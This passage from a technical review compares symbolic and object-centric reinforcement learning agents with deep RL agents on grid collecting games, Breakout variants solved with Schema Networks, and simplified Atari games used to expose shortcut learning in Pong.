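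The 1,000 epochs of 100 steps add up to 100,000 steps, the same as in Atari 100K and a very small budget for any agent that learns from pixels. The comparison therefore supports the claim about sample efficiency, but only on one easy game, and it doesn't show how well DQN could have done with more experience.

The plots also leave out the 5,000 images used to train the autoencoder. Garnelo and colleagues justify this by noting that every variant uses the same pre-training. The images equal only 50 epochs of frames, so counting them would hardly change the plots. Their content may matter more, because they showed objects scattered at random. Before the transfer test, the symbolic agent had played only on the grid, but its detector had already been trained on random layouts, whereas DQN had not.

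The percentage has a more serious weakness, because it rewards caution. An agent that collects ten crosses and nine circles gets 53%, and one that collects a single cross and then hides gets 100%, although both end with a score of 1. Garnelo and colleagues use this example to argue for the percentage, since it shows whether an agent reacts correctly to each kind of object. They add that their agent, with its limited view, can get stuck in a spot surrounded by circles and then spend most of the test avoiding them. The percentage overlooks this behaviour, so it makes their agent look better than it is. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues object to using the percentage without the accumulated score, and report both.

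### Crediting the right object

The 2018 study leaves out perception by giving the program the type and position of every object, so any failure must come from learning or decision-making. In its game, the player is a star, good objects are plus signs, bad objects are minus signs, and bricks limit where the player can go. The study's copy of the 2016 system keeps one table for each pair of object types and adds up the values, but drops pairs that don't include the player.

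The copy updates every table with the same reward, so the values for distant objects fill up with rewards those objects had nothing to do with. Suppose the player moves up onto a good object while a bad object lies two cells to the right of the player's starting position. The reward is 1, and the table for bad objects now records that moving up with a bad object two cells to the right earned a point. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues set the step size to 1, so a single such update overwrites the entry's previous value.

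Under their remedy, when the reward is not zero, the program updates only the table entry for the object at relative position (0,0), the one the player is touching. On steps without reward, it still updates all pairs. The rule works only because the designers know that reward comes from contact. In Space Invaders, the player scores when a bullet hits an enemy far from the ship, so the rule would have to involve the bullet.

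In a separate experiment, reported in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained agents to collect five fruits on a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Every agent received the same symbolic input, 110 binary digits encoding the player's position and the fruits present. One agent learned from the total reward, as DQN does, and the other had ten separate outputs, each of which learned only from the fruit at its own location. The agent with separate outputs learned clearly better, although the two networks were identical. Restricting each output to the player's position and its own fruit helped it further, while DQN got worse with the same restricted network. Much of the gain in this task came from using the symbols to decide which part of the agent should learn from which reward, and symbolic input alone was not enough.

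### Combining the values of several objects

The other change in the 2018 agent concerns the choice of move. Instead of simply adding the values, the agent divides each by the squared distance d² to the object it concerns:

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k} \frac{Q(s^k,a)}{d_k^2}$$

where k runs over the objects on the board. Nearby objects then dominate the decision. One example shows why this can help. Take a discount factor of 0.9, the value in the 2018 paper, so that a good object collected after m moves is worth 0.9^(m−1). The player stands at (0,0), and there are good objects at (1,0), (−3,0) and (−2,−1). If the player moves right, it collects the first object at once, worth 1, but each of the others is then four moves away, for a total of five moves and a value of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. If it moves left, each of the three is two moves away, for a total of three moves and a value of 0.81.

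| Good object at | d² | Value if the player moves right | Value if it moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| (−3, 0) | 9 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| (−2, −1) | 5 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Plain sum | | 2.31 | **2.43** |
| Sum of values divided by d² | | **1.20** | 1.06 |

Plain summing makes the player walk away from an object right next to it. Distance weighting makes it take that object first, which is the better choice. If the player moves right, it can collect the remaining two objects on moves 5 and 7, for a true total of 1 + 0.66 + 0.53 = 2.19. If it moves left, the best it can do is collect objects on moves 3, 5 and 9, for a total of 0.81 + 0.66 + 0.43 = 1.90.

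The plain sum for moving left, 2.43, is more than the player can get. Each of its three terms assumes that the player will head straight for a different object, and it can't head for all three at once. Cobo and colleagues call this the illusion of control. In their version of Space Invaders, it keeps the ship from firing. The ship can have only one bullet in the air at a time, so firing at the nearest enemy prevents it from firing at the others for the next few moments. The value for the nearest enemy is higher if the ship fires, but the values for the other enemies are higher if it waits, and the sum is higher for waiting.

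### What the two changes achieved

With a single good object on the board, the plain copy learned about as fast as the modified agent, and both needed far fewer steps than ordinary Q-learning as the board grew. This fits the diagnosis, because with one object it is clear which object earned the reward and there is nothing to add up. The two agents differed when there were many objects. After training on a fixed layout with good and bad objects, more than 90% of what the modified agent collected was good, and the 10% of random moves during training account for the rest. When the layout changed from game to game, the modified agent was the only one to learn an effective policy.

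The hardest test repeated the 2016 transfer experiment, in which agents trained on a fixed layout and then played random ones with no further learning. Close to 100% of the objects that the modified agent collected were good. The plain copy averaged 15%, well below the 50% of random play, because the many runs in which it collected nothing pulled down the average. Its accumulated score was still higher than that of ordinary Q-learning. The percentage overrates an agent that collects very little and underrates one that collects nothing, which is another reason to report the score too. Each of the two changes improved the copy when d'Avila Garcez and colleagues tried it alone, but only the combination did well on all the tasks.

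The 2018 paper's main comparison is indirect. It sets its own result of nearly 100% against 70% for the 2016 system and 50% for DQN, but takes the last two figures from the 2016 paper. The 2018 paper's own DQN did poorly even on the fixed layout, where the 2016 DQN had reached 100%, and the paper attributes this to limited tuning. The 2018 agents were also given perfect symbols, while the 2016 system had to find its objects in the image.

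The plain copy had better symbols than the original, so it is odd that it did so much worse. This may be because the original ignores objects beyond a certain radius, which is a crude form of distance weighting, whereas the copy seems to add up values for the whole board.

### Why a sum can paralyse an agent

Misplaced credit may not be the only reason the plain copy collects nothing in many of its runs. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents which add up separately learned Q values can get stuck even when every value is correct for its own object. Suppose a player stands with a wall to its south and has fruits two cells away to the north, east and west. Moving north brings it closer to one fruit and further from the other two, for a sum of γ + 2γ³. Bumping into the wall leaves each fruit two moves away, for a sum of 3γ². With γ =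 0.9, the sums are 2.36 for moving north and 2.43 for bumping into the wall. The player therefore bumps into the wall, and keeps doing so because the sums stay the same.

They call such a position an attractor. This one exists for any γ between 0.5 and 1. The 2018 distance weighting would not remove it, because the fruits are all equally far away, so every value is divided by the same number and the order of the values stays the same.

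The cause is the Q-learning update, which takes the maximum over the next actions separately in each table. When the agent adds the tables, it gets a sum of maxima, as if it could take a different action for each object. It needs the maximum of the sums, because it will take only one action. The sum of maxima is never smaller, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every object.

Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a maze with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts that move at random. With γ = 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost optimally because distant fruits counted for very little. But with a low γ, the player could no longer perceive distant fruits once the researchers added noise to the rewards.

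Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already shown, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that adding the parts' values gives a globally optimal policy if every part learns by Sarsa, which updates toward the value of the action the whole agent actually takes next instead of the maximum value. With local Q-learning, the result is suboptimal. But the guarantee requires every part to see the whole state, as Cobo and colleagues point out, and this gives up the small tables that made learning fast. The "empathic" method of Laroche and colleagues, in which each part predicts the action the whole agent would choose, has the same trade-off. It provably reaches the optimum when every part sees the whole state, but there is no guarantee when each part sees only the player and its own fruit. On Pac-Boy, the method still learned a near-optimal policy within ten epochs with these partial views.

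Van Seijen and colleagues instead had each part learn the value of moving at random after the next step. Because every part assumes the same random play, their values sum to exactly the value of random play on the whole task. This version did best in their fruit task. But in a maze with ghosts it makes the player too timid, because a player moving at random near a ghost is likely to run into it.

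Cobo and colleagues' agent chooses moves without the sum. It uses the random-play values only to measure risk, and rules out any move whose value for some object falls below a threshold learned for each class. From the remaining moves, it picks the one with the highest value for any single object. In Space Invaders, the ship therefore goes after the enemy it can kill fastest while keeping its distance from the bombs, and the agent outperformed agents that used plain sums.

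### When a learned habit does harm

In their last experiment, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues trained agents on a very small board with one good object, worth 1 point, and one bad object, worth −10. They picked the best of ten training runs for each algorithm and tested it, without further learning, on two other small boards. On one, both the plain copy and their modified agent avoided the bad object and collected the good one. On the other, both took the bad object first in every game. Ordinary Q-learning did better than either there because it moved at random, and DQN collected nothing. Researchers call this negative transfer, meaning that earlier training makes performance worse than it would have been without it.

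Distance weighting could not prevent the failure because the tables lacked the necessary information. Q-learning stores a value for each action in each situation. During training, the agent had never stood below a bad object and moved up, so the table held no penalty for that case. The values learned for the good object favoured moving up and to the right, which on the new board led the agent straight onto the bad one. A person would conclude from one collision that the object is bad from every side, but the agent has to learn this separately for each direction of approach, even though its symbols already record that the object is of the bad type. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning's inability to generalise over situations independently of the actions taken in them.

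This failure arose although the rules of the game stayed the same. Badreddine and Spranger (2019), in *Injecting Prior Knowledge for Transfer Learning into Reinforcement Learning Algorithms using Logic Tensor Networks*, changed the rules as well. Their game, inspired by the 2016 one, has circles, squares and crosses on a 5 × 5 grid. They compared three versions of a DQN-type agent. The first received only the image. The second also received maps showing which type of object was in each cell, produced by detectors trained beforehand. The third received all of this plus maps of which objects to go to and which to avoid, which the program derived from stated rules such as "every circle is something to go to". They regard the summing in the 2016 and 2018 systems as a heuristic, and let the network learn how to combine the image and the symbols.

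In one experiment, only the colours of the objects and the background changed, every 50 epochs. The agent with just the image had to relearn the game each time. The agent with the type maps learned faster, and its drop in performance shrank with each change, because the maps label a circle the same way whatever its colour. Adding the go-to and avoid maps made almost no difference. In the other experiment, the objects' roles changed, so circles could be good in one phase and bad in the next. The type maps did not help here, and only the agent with the go-to and avoid maps coped better with each change.

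Neither result is zero-shot transfer, because an epoch lasted 200,000 steps and the agent kept learning for 10 million steps between changes. A person also supplied new rules for every phase, and those rules made the difference when the roles changed.

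## Breakout with the layout changed: learning causes and planning with them

The agents in the collecting game stored how much reward each move had earned, so a collision from one side taught them nothing about the other sides. An agent can instead learn what its actions do and use that to plan its moves. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes such an agent. It trained on Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, then played a rearranged version without further training. One baseline was an ordinary deep RL agent that received object labels along with the image, so the experiment gives some idea of how much symbolic input achieves without a symbolic model.

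### How a schema predicts

The agent's input is a list of entities, which a vision system is supposed to supply. In Breakout, each pixel of each object is a separate entity with 53 yes-or-no attributes: 21 for parts of bricks, 30 for parts of the paddle, one for walls and one for the ball. Only one of these attributes is true for any entity. Each position an entity could occupy is also a yes-or-no variable.

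A schema is a rule that predicts an attribute of an entity will be true at the next step if all the rule's preconditions are true now. The preconditions can be attributes of the entity or of its neighbours, and one of them can be an action. Some schemas predict rewards. Schemas refer to relative positions, so one schema applies anywhere on the screen, much as one rule about walls covered the whole taxi grid in DOORMAX.

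Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020), in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the method in a form that is easier to write out. Their entities are the cells of the screen, and the attributes record what is in each cell, including "nothing". Their schemas look at the last two frames, which shows the direction of movement. In this form, the following schema makes a ball that comes from the upper left bounce off the paddle:

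$$\text{ball}_{t+1}(c,r) \leftarrow \text{ball}_{t-1}(c-2,\,r) \wedge \text{ball}_{t}(c-1,\,r+1) \wedge \text{paddle}_{t}(c-1,\,r+2)$$

Here c is the column and r the row, numbered as on the screen of the toy paddle game, and ∧ means "and". Suppose the ball was in column 3, row 4, and is now in column 4, row 5, and the paddle covers columns 4 and 5 of row 6. With c = 5 and r = 4, all three preconditions hold, so the schema predicts that the ball will be in column 5, row 4, on its way up. If someone moves the paddle to row 4, the same schema predicts the bounce there with r = 2.

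The ball could also reach column 5, row 4 by flying straight on or by bouncing off a wall. Each of these causes has its own schema, and the attribute becomes true if any of them fires:

$$\text{next value} = \text{OR}(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k, \Lambda)$$

The φ's are the schemas that predict this attribute. The last term, Λ, is the self-transition, which keeps a position as it is when no schema predicts a change. A brick that nothing hits therefore stays where it is, and the agent needs no rules for things that stay the same.

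DOORMAX, the algorithm from the taxi task, has no such OR and merges all the cases where an effect occurred into one condition. Suppose it described a ball with two facts, "touching the paddle" and "touching a brick". A bounce off the paddle gives the string 10 and a bounce off a brick gives 01. Merging them gives \*\*, a rule that the ball always bounces.

### Learning schemas from examples

The program turns each observation into a row x of zeros and ones that describes an entity and its neighbourhood, with a label y for whether the attribute was true one step later. Finding the simplest set of schemas with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so Kansky and colleagues add schemas one at a time. For each new schema, the program picks a success that no existing schema predicts and solves a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly:

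$$\min_{w} \sum_{n:\,y_n=1} (1-x_n)\cdot w \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} (1-x_n)\cdot w \ge 1 & \text{for every } n \text{ with } y_n = 0 \\ (1-x_n)\cdot w = 0 & \text{for the chosen success} \end{cases}$$

The vector w has a 1 for every precondition of the schema, and (1 − xₙ)·w counts the preconditions that observation n fails to meet. Every failure must leave at least one precondition unmet, the chosen success must meet them all, and the other successes should leave as few unmet as possible. A second linear program then removes every unnecessary precondition. The solver may set entries of w anywhere between 0 and 1, but they are usually exactly 0 or 1.

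A small example shows what the program can get wrong:

| Observation | Ball arriving | Paddle underneath | Player moves left | Ball bounces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The shortest schema that fits is "if the player moves left, the ball bounces", because the player happened to move left in the one case with a bounce and in neither case without one. Suppose the agent later moves left with no ball nearby and nothing bounces, and then sees a bounce while the paddle stands still. The first observation contradicts the schema, so Gorodetskiy and colleagues' program deletes it, as it does any schema that has made a false prediction. The only schema that fits all five observations requires both the ball and the paddle.

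Some schemas still reflect coincidences after training. Gorodetskiy and colleagues found schemas that depended on actions that had no influence in the game, and designed their planner to work around them. Calling the schemas "causal" is therefore a slight overstatement. The method has no separate test for causes and relies on varied experience to rule out coincidences. The agent gathers that experience by acting on the schemas it has learned so far, with an occasional random move.

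### Planning backwards from a reward

The agent never learns a policy. At each step, it looks for a reward that it can reach within a fixed number of steps and works backwards to the actions that lead there. Suppose the toy screen has a brick in column 8, row 1. The ball is in column 3, row 4, heading down and to the right, and the paddle covers columns 5 and 6. The planner reasons as follows:

1. A reward at step 5 requires the ball to be in column 7, row 2 at step 4, heading up and to the right towards the brick.
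2. To get there, it must be in column 6, row 3 at step 3 and in column 5, row 4 at step 2.
3. The bounce schema puts it in column 5, row 4 if the paddle is in column 4 at step 1.
4. The paddle reaches column 4 if the player moves left now.

The agent moves left. If someone puts a wall in column 6, row 3, the schema for free flight no longer applies there, because it requires an empty cell. This route then fails, and the planner tries to reach another reward using the same schemas.

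In the full system, a forward pass first marks every reward that looks reachable. It may mark some that aren't, such as a reward that would need the paddle to be in two places at once. The planner takes the soonest marked reward and searches backwards from it. If the search fails, it moves on to the next. Once it has a plan, it tries to avoid as many negative rewards as it can without giving up the positive one.

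### Scores on the rearranged games

Kansky and colleagues compared Schema Networks mainly with A3C. One version of A3C saw only the image. The other also received 34 extra layers, each as large as the image, which marked the pixels of each type of shape and the parts of the paddle. A3C trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout. Schema Networks trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version, so even the standard game was new to them. Then all of them played four variants without further training:

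- In Offset Paddle, the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- In Middle Wall, a wall in the middle of the screen blocks the ball, and the player has to aim around it.
- In Random Target, a block of bricks jumps to a new place whenever the ball hits it.
- In Juggling, there are no bricks and the player has to keep three balls in the air. The best possible score is zero, according to Vicarious' *Breakout Environments from Schema Network ICML '17 Paper*, the guide to the released games.

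| Average score (± standard deviation) | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset Paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle Wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random Target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

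Schema Networks played Juggling almost perfectly and scored about as well with the raised paddle or the extra wall as in the standard game. They also beat Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C that freezes the network trained on the old task and connects a new one to it. After 100,000 frames of training on the standard game, a Progressive Network needed much of another 45,000 frames to learn Middle Wall. The Schema Network needed no more training because the ball moved by the same rules.

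### How much the labels achieved alone

The two versions of A3C let us split the gain into what the entity labels added to A3C (first column below) and what Schema Networks added on top of that (second column).

| Variant | Gain from the labels | Further gain from Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Offset Paddle | 10.50 | 30.32 |
| Middle Wall | −1.55 | 27.22 |
| Random Target | 0.05 | 14.50 |
| Juggling | 21.83 | 17.41 |

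On the first three variants, most or nearly all of the gain came from the learned model and the planning. The labels did not help A3C on Middle Wall and Random Target, where the player has to aim. They helped most in Juggling, probably because that game is mainly about reacting to balls, though the labelled A3C still dropped many of them. Its scores vary by 14 to 17 points on three of the variants, so the smaller gains and losses could be due to chance. The researchers' paper suggests that entity input can improve the generalisation of agents like A3C, while their post from the same summer, Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017), calls the improvement minor.

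The second column shows the combined effect of rules that apply everywhere, the search for causes and the planner. Kansky and colleagues didn't test a neural world model with a planner, so their results can't show whether planning would have been enough without symbols. Other work suggests that it often isn't. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) froze the neural world models learned by five agents that play Pong well, and trained a new policy inside each model. In four of the five cases, the new policy scored more than 29 points lower than the original agent, in a game where scores run from −21 to 21. There was only one training run per agent. *Before We Adapt* (2026) discusses work by Prasanna and colleagues (2024), who found that Dreamer, a well-known agent with a neural world model, also transferred poorly to changed conditions without further training.

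Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, came closer to keeping the planning fixed while changing the representation. They started from UniZero, an agent that plans by searching through the predictions of a neural world model, and replaced its single description of each image with a set of learned object descriptions. Across eight tasks, including robot manipulation, their agent scored higher early in training than agents that searched without objects. It also weighs objects by their relevance to the decision, which may account for part of the gain. Together with the Breakout results, this suggests that objects help agents that plan more reliably than they help agents that only react.

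### Did the agents learn what causes reward?

In another experiment, bricks of six colours were worth +1 point and bricks of two colours were worth −1. During training, bricks of all colours appeared in random places. In the test game, Half Negative Bricks, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other, so an agent that had learned the role of colour should aim for the good side. In the published paper, Schema Networks averaged 5.77, A3C with labels 1.55 and A3C with only the image −3.80.

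This is the least secure result. In the anonymous submission draft of *Schema Networks* (2017), the scores are 6.34 for Schema Networks, −1.75 for A3C with labels and 5.95 for A3C with only the image. The image-only agent nearly matches Schema Networks in the draft but comes last in the published version. A3C's average is near zero in the draft's text, so the 5.95 may be a mistake. Schema Networks also trained on a smaller game in the draft than in the final paper. Their score barely changed between versions, which supports the claim that they learned the role of colour, but the comparison with A3C is much weaker.

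### Was A3C a fair opponent?

The published A3C scores on the four variants are averages of the best two of five training runs, while the Schema Networks scores are averages of all five. This selection favours A3C, but two runs are weak evidence of how an agent usually performs. The amount of training matters more. In Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, A3C took 43 million frames to reach a score of 302 on Atari Breakout, over 200 times as many as it had in Vicarious' experiments. Vicarious' games are simpler than Atari Breakout, and the company reports that A3C played the standard version at an expert level, but longer training might still have helped on the variants.

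Gamrian and Goldberg's results make it unlikely that longer training would have closed the gap. They changed only the look of the game, for example by drawing green lines or a rectangle in the background. Their fully trained agent, which scored 302 on the original, scored between 0 and 3 on the four altered versions. Continuing to train it on an altered version was no faster than training a new agent from scratch.

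They also restored the score without symbols. A second network learned to translate images of the altered game back into the original look, and the old policy scored between 300 and 362 when it played on the translated images. This is not strict zero-shot transfer, because the translator needed images from the altered game and the researchers chose its best version by letting the agent play that game. The method also suits only changes in appearance. In Middle Wall, a translator that erased the wall from the picture would hide what the ball bounces off.

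Deep agents do better on some other changes. The original Breakout cartridge had 24 versions of the game, with options such as a narrower paddle, an invisible wall of bricks or a ball that flies through bricks. Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, trained a successor of DQN on the basic version for 200 million steps and tested it on the rest. Of the three games they studied, Breakout had the highest zero-shot transfer. In a few cases, including Timed Breakout, where the ball moves exactly as in the basic game, the agent beat agents trained on the variant itself. On most variants, it played far from optimally. Unlike Gamrian and Goldberg, they found that training the old network further usually beat training a new one for the same 10 million steps. Their variants reuse the original graphics, which may be why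 the old network remained useful.

Deep agents seem to lack the ability to aim. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, rebuilt Breakout so that researchers can pause and edit a game. They launched the ball at 72 angles, and a PPO agent coped with nearly all of them, though it had never seen most of them in training. Then they removed all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would open a tunnel to the space behind the wall. The agent didn't aim for that brick, but sent the ball to the same places whatever the arrangement. This fits A3C's low scores on Middle Wall and Random Target. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly found that deep Q-networks chose badly in situations only slightly different from those they usually met.

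Each group used its own variants, so these scores are not directly comparable. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted that the field had no common testbed for generalisation.

### Other games and random events

Gorodetskiy and colleagues' version is the closest thing to an independent replication. It learned to play their Breakout and, without further training, kept a similar average score when they added a second ball. In some games, the agent left bricks standing because, once it had cleared a way to the top wall, the remaining rewards were beyond its planning horizon. DQN needed many more steps to reach the same score, but they ran it only once.

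Vicarious also built its own version of Space Invaders, with a maximum score of 50. Schema Networks scored 46.5 and A3C 44.2. When the bunkers were raised by 3%, A3C fell to 34.5, a much milder loss than in Breakout, while Schema Networks still scored 45.4. With a single alien, Schema Networks scored 9.7, and A3C scored 6.9, slightly less than random play at 7.5. Schema Networks planned here by simulating possible futures forwards, which was enough because even random moves soon lead to a reward in this game. Working backwards from a reward matters more where rewards are rare, as in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Vicarious shows a Schema Network solving larger Sokoban levels after training on small ones, but gives no success rates.

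All of these Schema Network results were obtained with correct object labels. Vicarious considers it easy to extract objects from Atari images, but the paper doesn't test wrong labels, and a missed wall would make the planner's route impossible. *Object-Oriented Dynamics Predictor* (2018) and *Object-Oriented Dynamics Learning through Multi-Level Abstraction* (2019) present networks that learn from images both what the objects are and how they move. The 2018 paper reports better predictions in new layouts than previous methods.

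The method also depends on a predictable world. If the same situation leads to a bounce once and to a miss another time, no schema can satisfy the linear program, so Kansky and colleagues remove such contradictions from the data before learning. Vicarious also filtered out unpredictable events for Space Invaders. The company argues that random events in the Atari benchmark exist to defeat agents that memorise, and that its tests on new variants already rule out memorisation. This reasonably answers the suspicion of memorisation, but a rule that must never be wrong still cannot describe an enemy that turns left half the time. *One Life to Learn* (2025) addresses this problem with a symbolic world model that an agent learns from limited exploration of a game with random events.

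## Atari games made easier: do object-based agents avoid shortcuts?

In Atari Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down one side of the screen and try to get a ball past the other player. The first to 21 points wins, and the final score is points won minus points lost. The opponent is a program that moves its paddle to follow the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by watching the opponent's and ignoring the ball.

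Deep RL agents seem to learn this shortcut. They win the normal game easily. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the same agents did no better than random play, even though the opponent kept playing and nothing about the ball had changed.

Researchers call a cue like the opponent's paddle a shortcut because it correlates with reward in training but isn't what the task is about. An earlier case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in 2022, the trained agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level. CoinRun's randomly generated levels didn't prevent this, because the coin's position never varied in training.

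Shortcuts are hard to spot from outside. Importance maps, which show the parts of an image that influence an agent's decision, highlighted the ball and both paddles in Pong, so an observer would have concluded that the agents were following the ball.

### Reading the objects out of the game

Delfosse and colleagues found the Pong shortcut using a symbolic agent whose decisions a person can read. Its symbols come from OCAtari, a software package that lists the type, position, size and colour of each object in an Atari game. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of producing the list.

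One way to find the objects is to search the image for the colours that each game uses for them, in the places where they can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but the program can tell them apart because the score is never inside the playing field.

The other method reads the console's 128 bytes of working memory. To find out what each byte means, the researchers let people and agents play while the image method tracked the objects, then looked for bytes whose values correlated with an object's position. They also changed single bytes and watched how the screen changed. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than filtering the image, and it can follow an object that blinks or passes behind another.

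On seven games, the memory method's object lists matched the image method's with an average F1 score of 94%. F1 penalises both missed and invented objects. Two neural networks that discover objects without labels scored 77% and 31%. Agents that use OCAtari therefore get almost perfect symbols, but people had to decode each game separately. The lists also leave out the background, including the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man.

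### Finding the misleading concept and removing it

The symbolic agents are called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A concept bottleneck is a stage of a program that all information must pass through as concepts people understand. SCoBots have two, first the object list and then a set of relations that fixed functions compute from it, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these relations. An algorithm called VIPER then copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

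In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because the left flag is more than 15 horizontal pixels away, which makes sense. In Pong, the agent's move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found out how the opponent moves only after noticing this. They suspect that the agent prefers the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen. That would explain the behaviour of pixel agents better than that of SCoBots, which read object positions from memory.

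One fix was to delete the opponent from the object list, so that no relation could involve it, and train the agent on the remaining objects. This agent averaged 17.5 in normal Pong, against 17.2 for the version that could see the opponent and 16.4 for a pixel agent, so it did not need to see the opponent to win. It also kept playing well when the opponent was invisible. Another fix kept the full object list and added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either, and a beginner agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

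Both repairs needed a person who read the tree, knew the game and noticed the error. The symbols made the error visible and easy to delete, but they didn't stop the agent from learning the shortcut. Without the deletion, SCoBots failed against the invisible opponent just as the pixel agents did.

After 20 million frames of training, SCoBots scored better than pixel agents in five of nine games and about as well in the other four. When Delfosse and colleagues degraded the symbols by hiding 5% of the objects and randomly shifting positions by about three pixels, versions that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned comparably well in every game except Kangaroo.

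### Why make the games easier?

A drop in score is most informative when the changed game is easier than the original. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (May 2025) is based on this idea and defines a simplification as a change after which people score at least as well as before.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that changes Atari games by overwriting bytes of the console's memory while they run, because the source code is not public and the rules can't be rewritten there. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road full of cars, setting the ten bytes that hold the cars' colours to 0 makes every car black. Pong stores the opponent's position in two bytes, 21 and 50. Changing byte 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step, but changing byte 21 moves the paddle. In the Lazy Enemy variation,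 the tool keeps writing the opponent's old position back while the ball is flying towards the agent, so the opponent stands still until the agent has returned the ball.

The 2024 paper also shows that Lazy Enemy is no harder to learn than normal Pong. PPO agents trained on Lazy Enemy scored 18.1 on it, while agents trained and tested on normal Pong scored 16.0. Agents trained on normal Pong but tested on Lazy Enemy scored −12.6.

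For the 2025 study, the researchers tested agents on 17 games and 32 variations of them, one to four per game. The agents had trained only on the original games. Most trained for 200 million frames, about 39 days of non-stop play at 60 frames a second, but the agents with object masks, described below, trained for 40 million. Six agents learned from pixels: DQN, three of its successors, PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that gathers experience on many machines at once. The others used objects in some form. Each agent played every variation 30 times, with no further training.

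The study measures the change in performance after subtracting what random play earns:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}} - R_{\text{mod}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play, each measured in both the original and the modified game. PPO scored 18 in the original Pong and −15 in the modified version, Lazy Enemy, while random play scores −20.6 in both. PPO's margin over random play therefore fell from 38.6 to 5.6, a loss of 85%.

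### People and agents on the same changes

To check that the variations are easier, the researchers recruited players online and gave each of them one game. Players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, leaving 128 (one passage of the paper gives 134). People did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars but gives more points per robbery, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze.

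Every agent's overall score dropped. The table gives original and modified scores for some of the games. The "object list" agent is a neural network trained with PPO on OCAtari's list, without SCoBots' relations or decision tree.

| Game and change | People | PPO, pixels | IMPALA, pixels | Object list | SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turned red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 87 → 87 | 51 → 51 |
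| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 1,163 → 61 | 720 → 108 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 4,583 → 210 | 3,620 → 90 |

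In the first two rows, only colours change. The pixel agents' performance collapses, but the symbolic agents are unaffected because a red paddle is still a paddle at the same position. In the other rows, the gameplay changes, and the symbolic agents' performance mostly collapses too.

SCoBots lost the smallest share of their score of any agent when the games were made easier, about 20% overall and less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games that people also played. Some of this stability means little, because an agent that plays badly in both versions also has a small percentage loss. In Breakout, SCoBots kept all of their score, but that score was only 21 points, compared with 391 for PPO in the original game.

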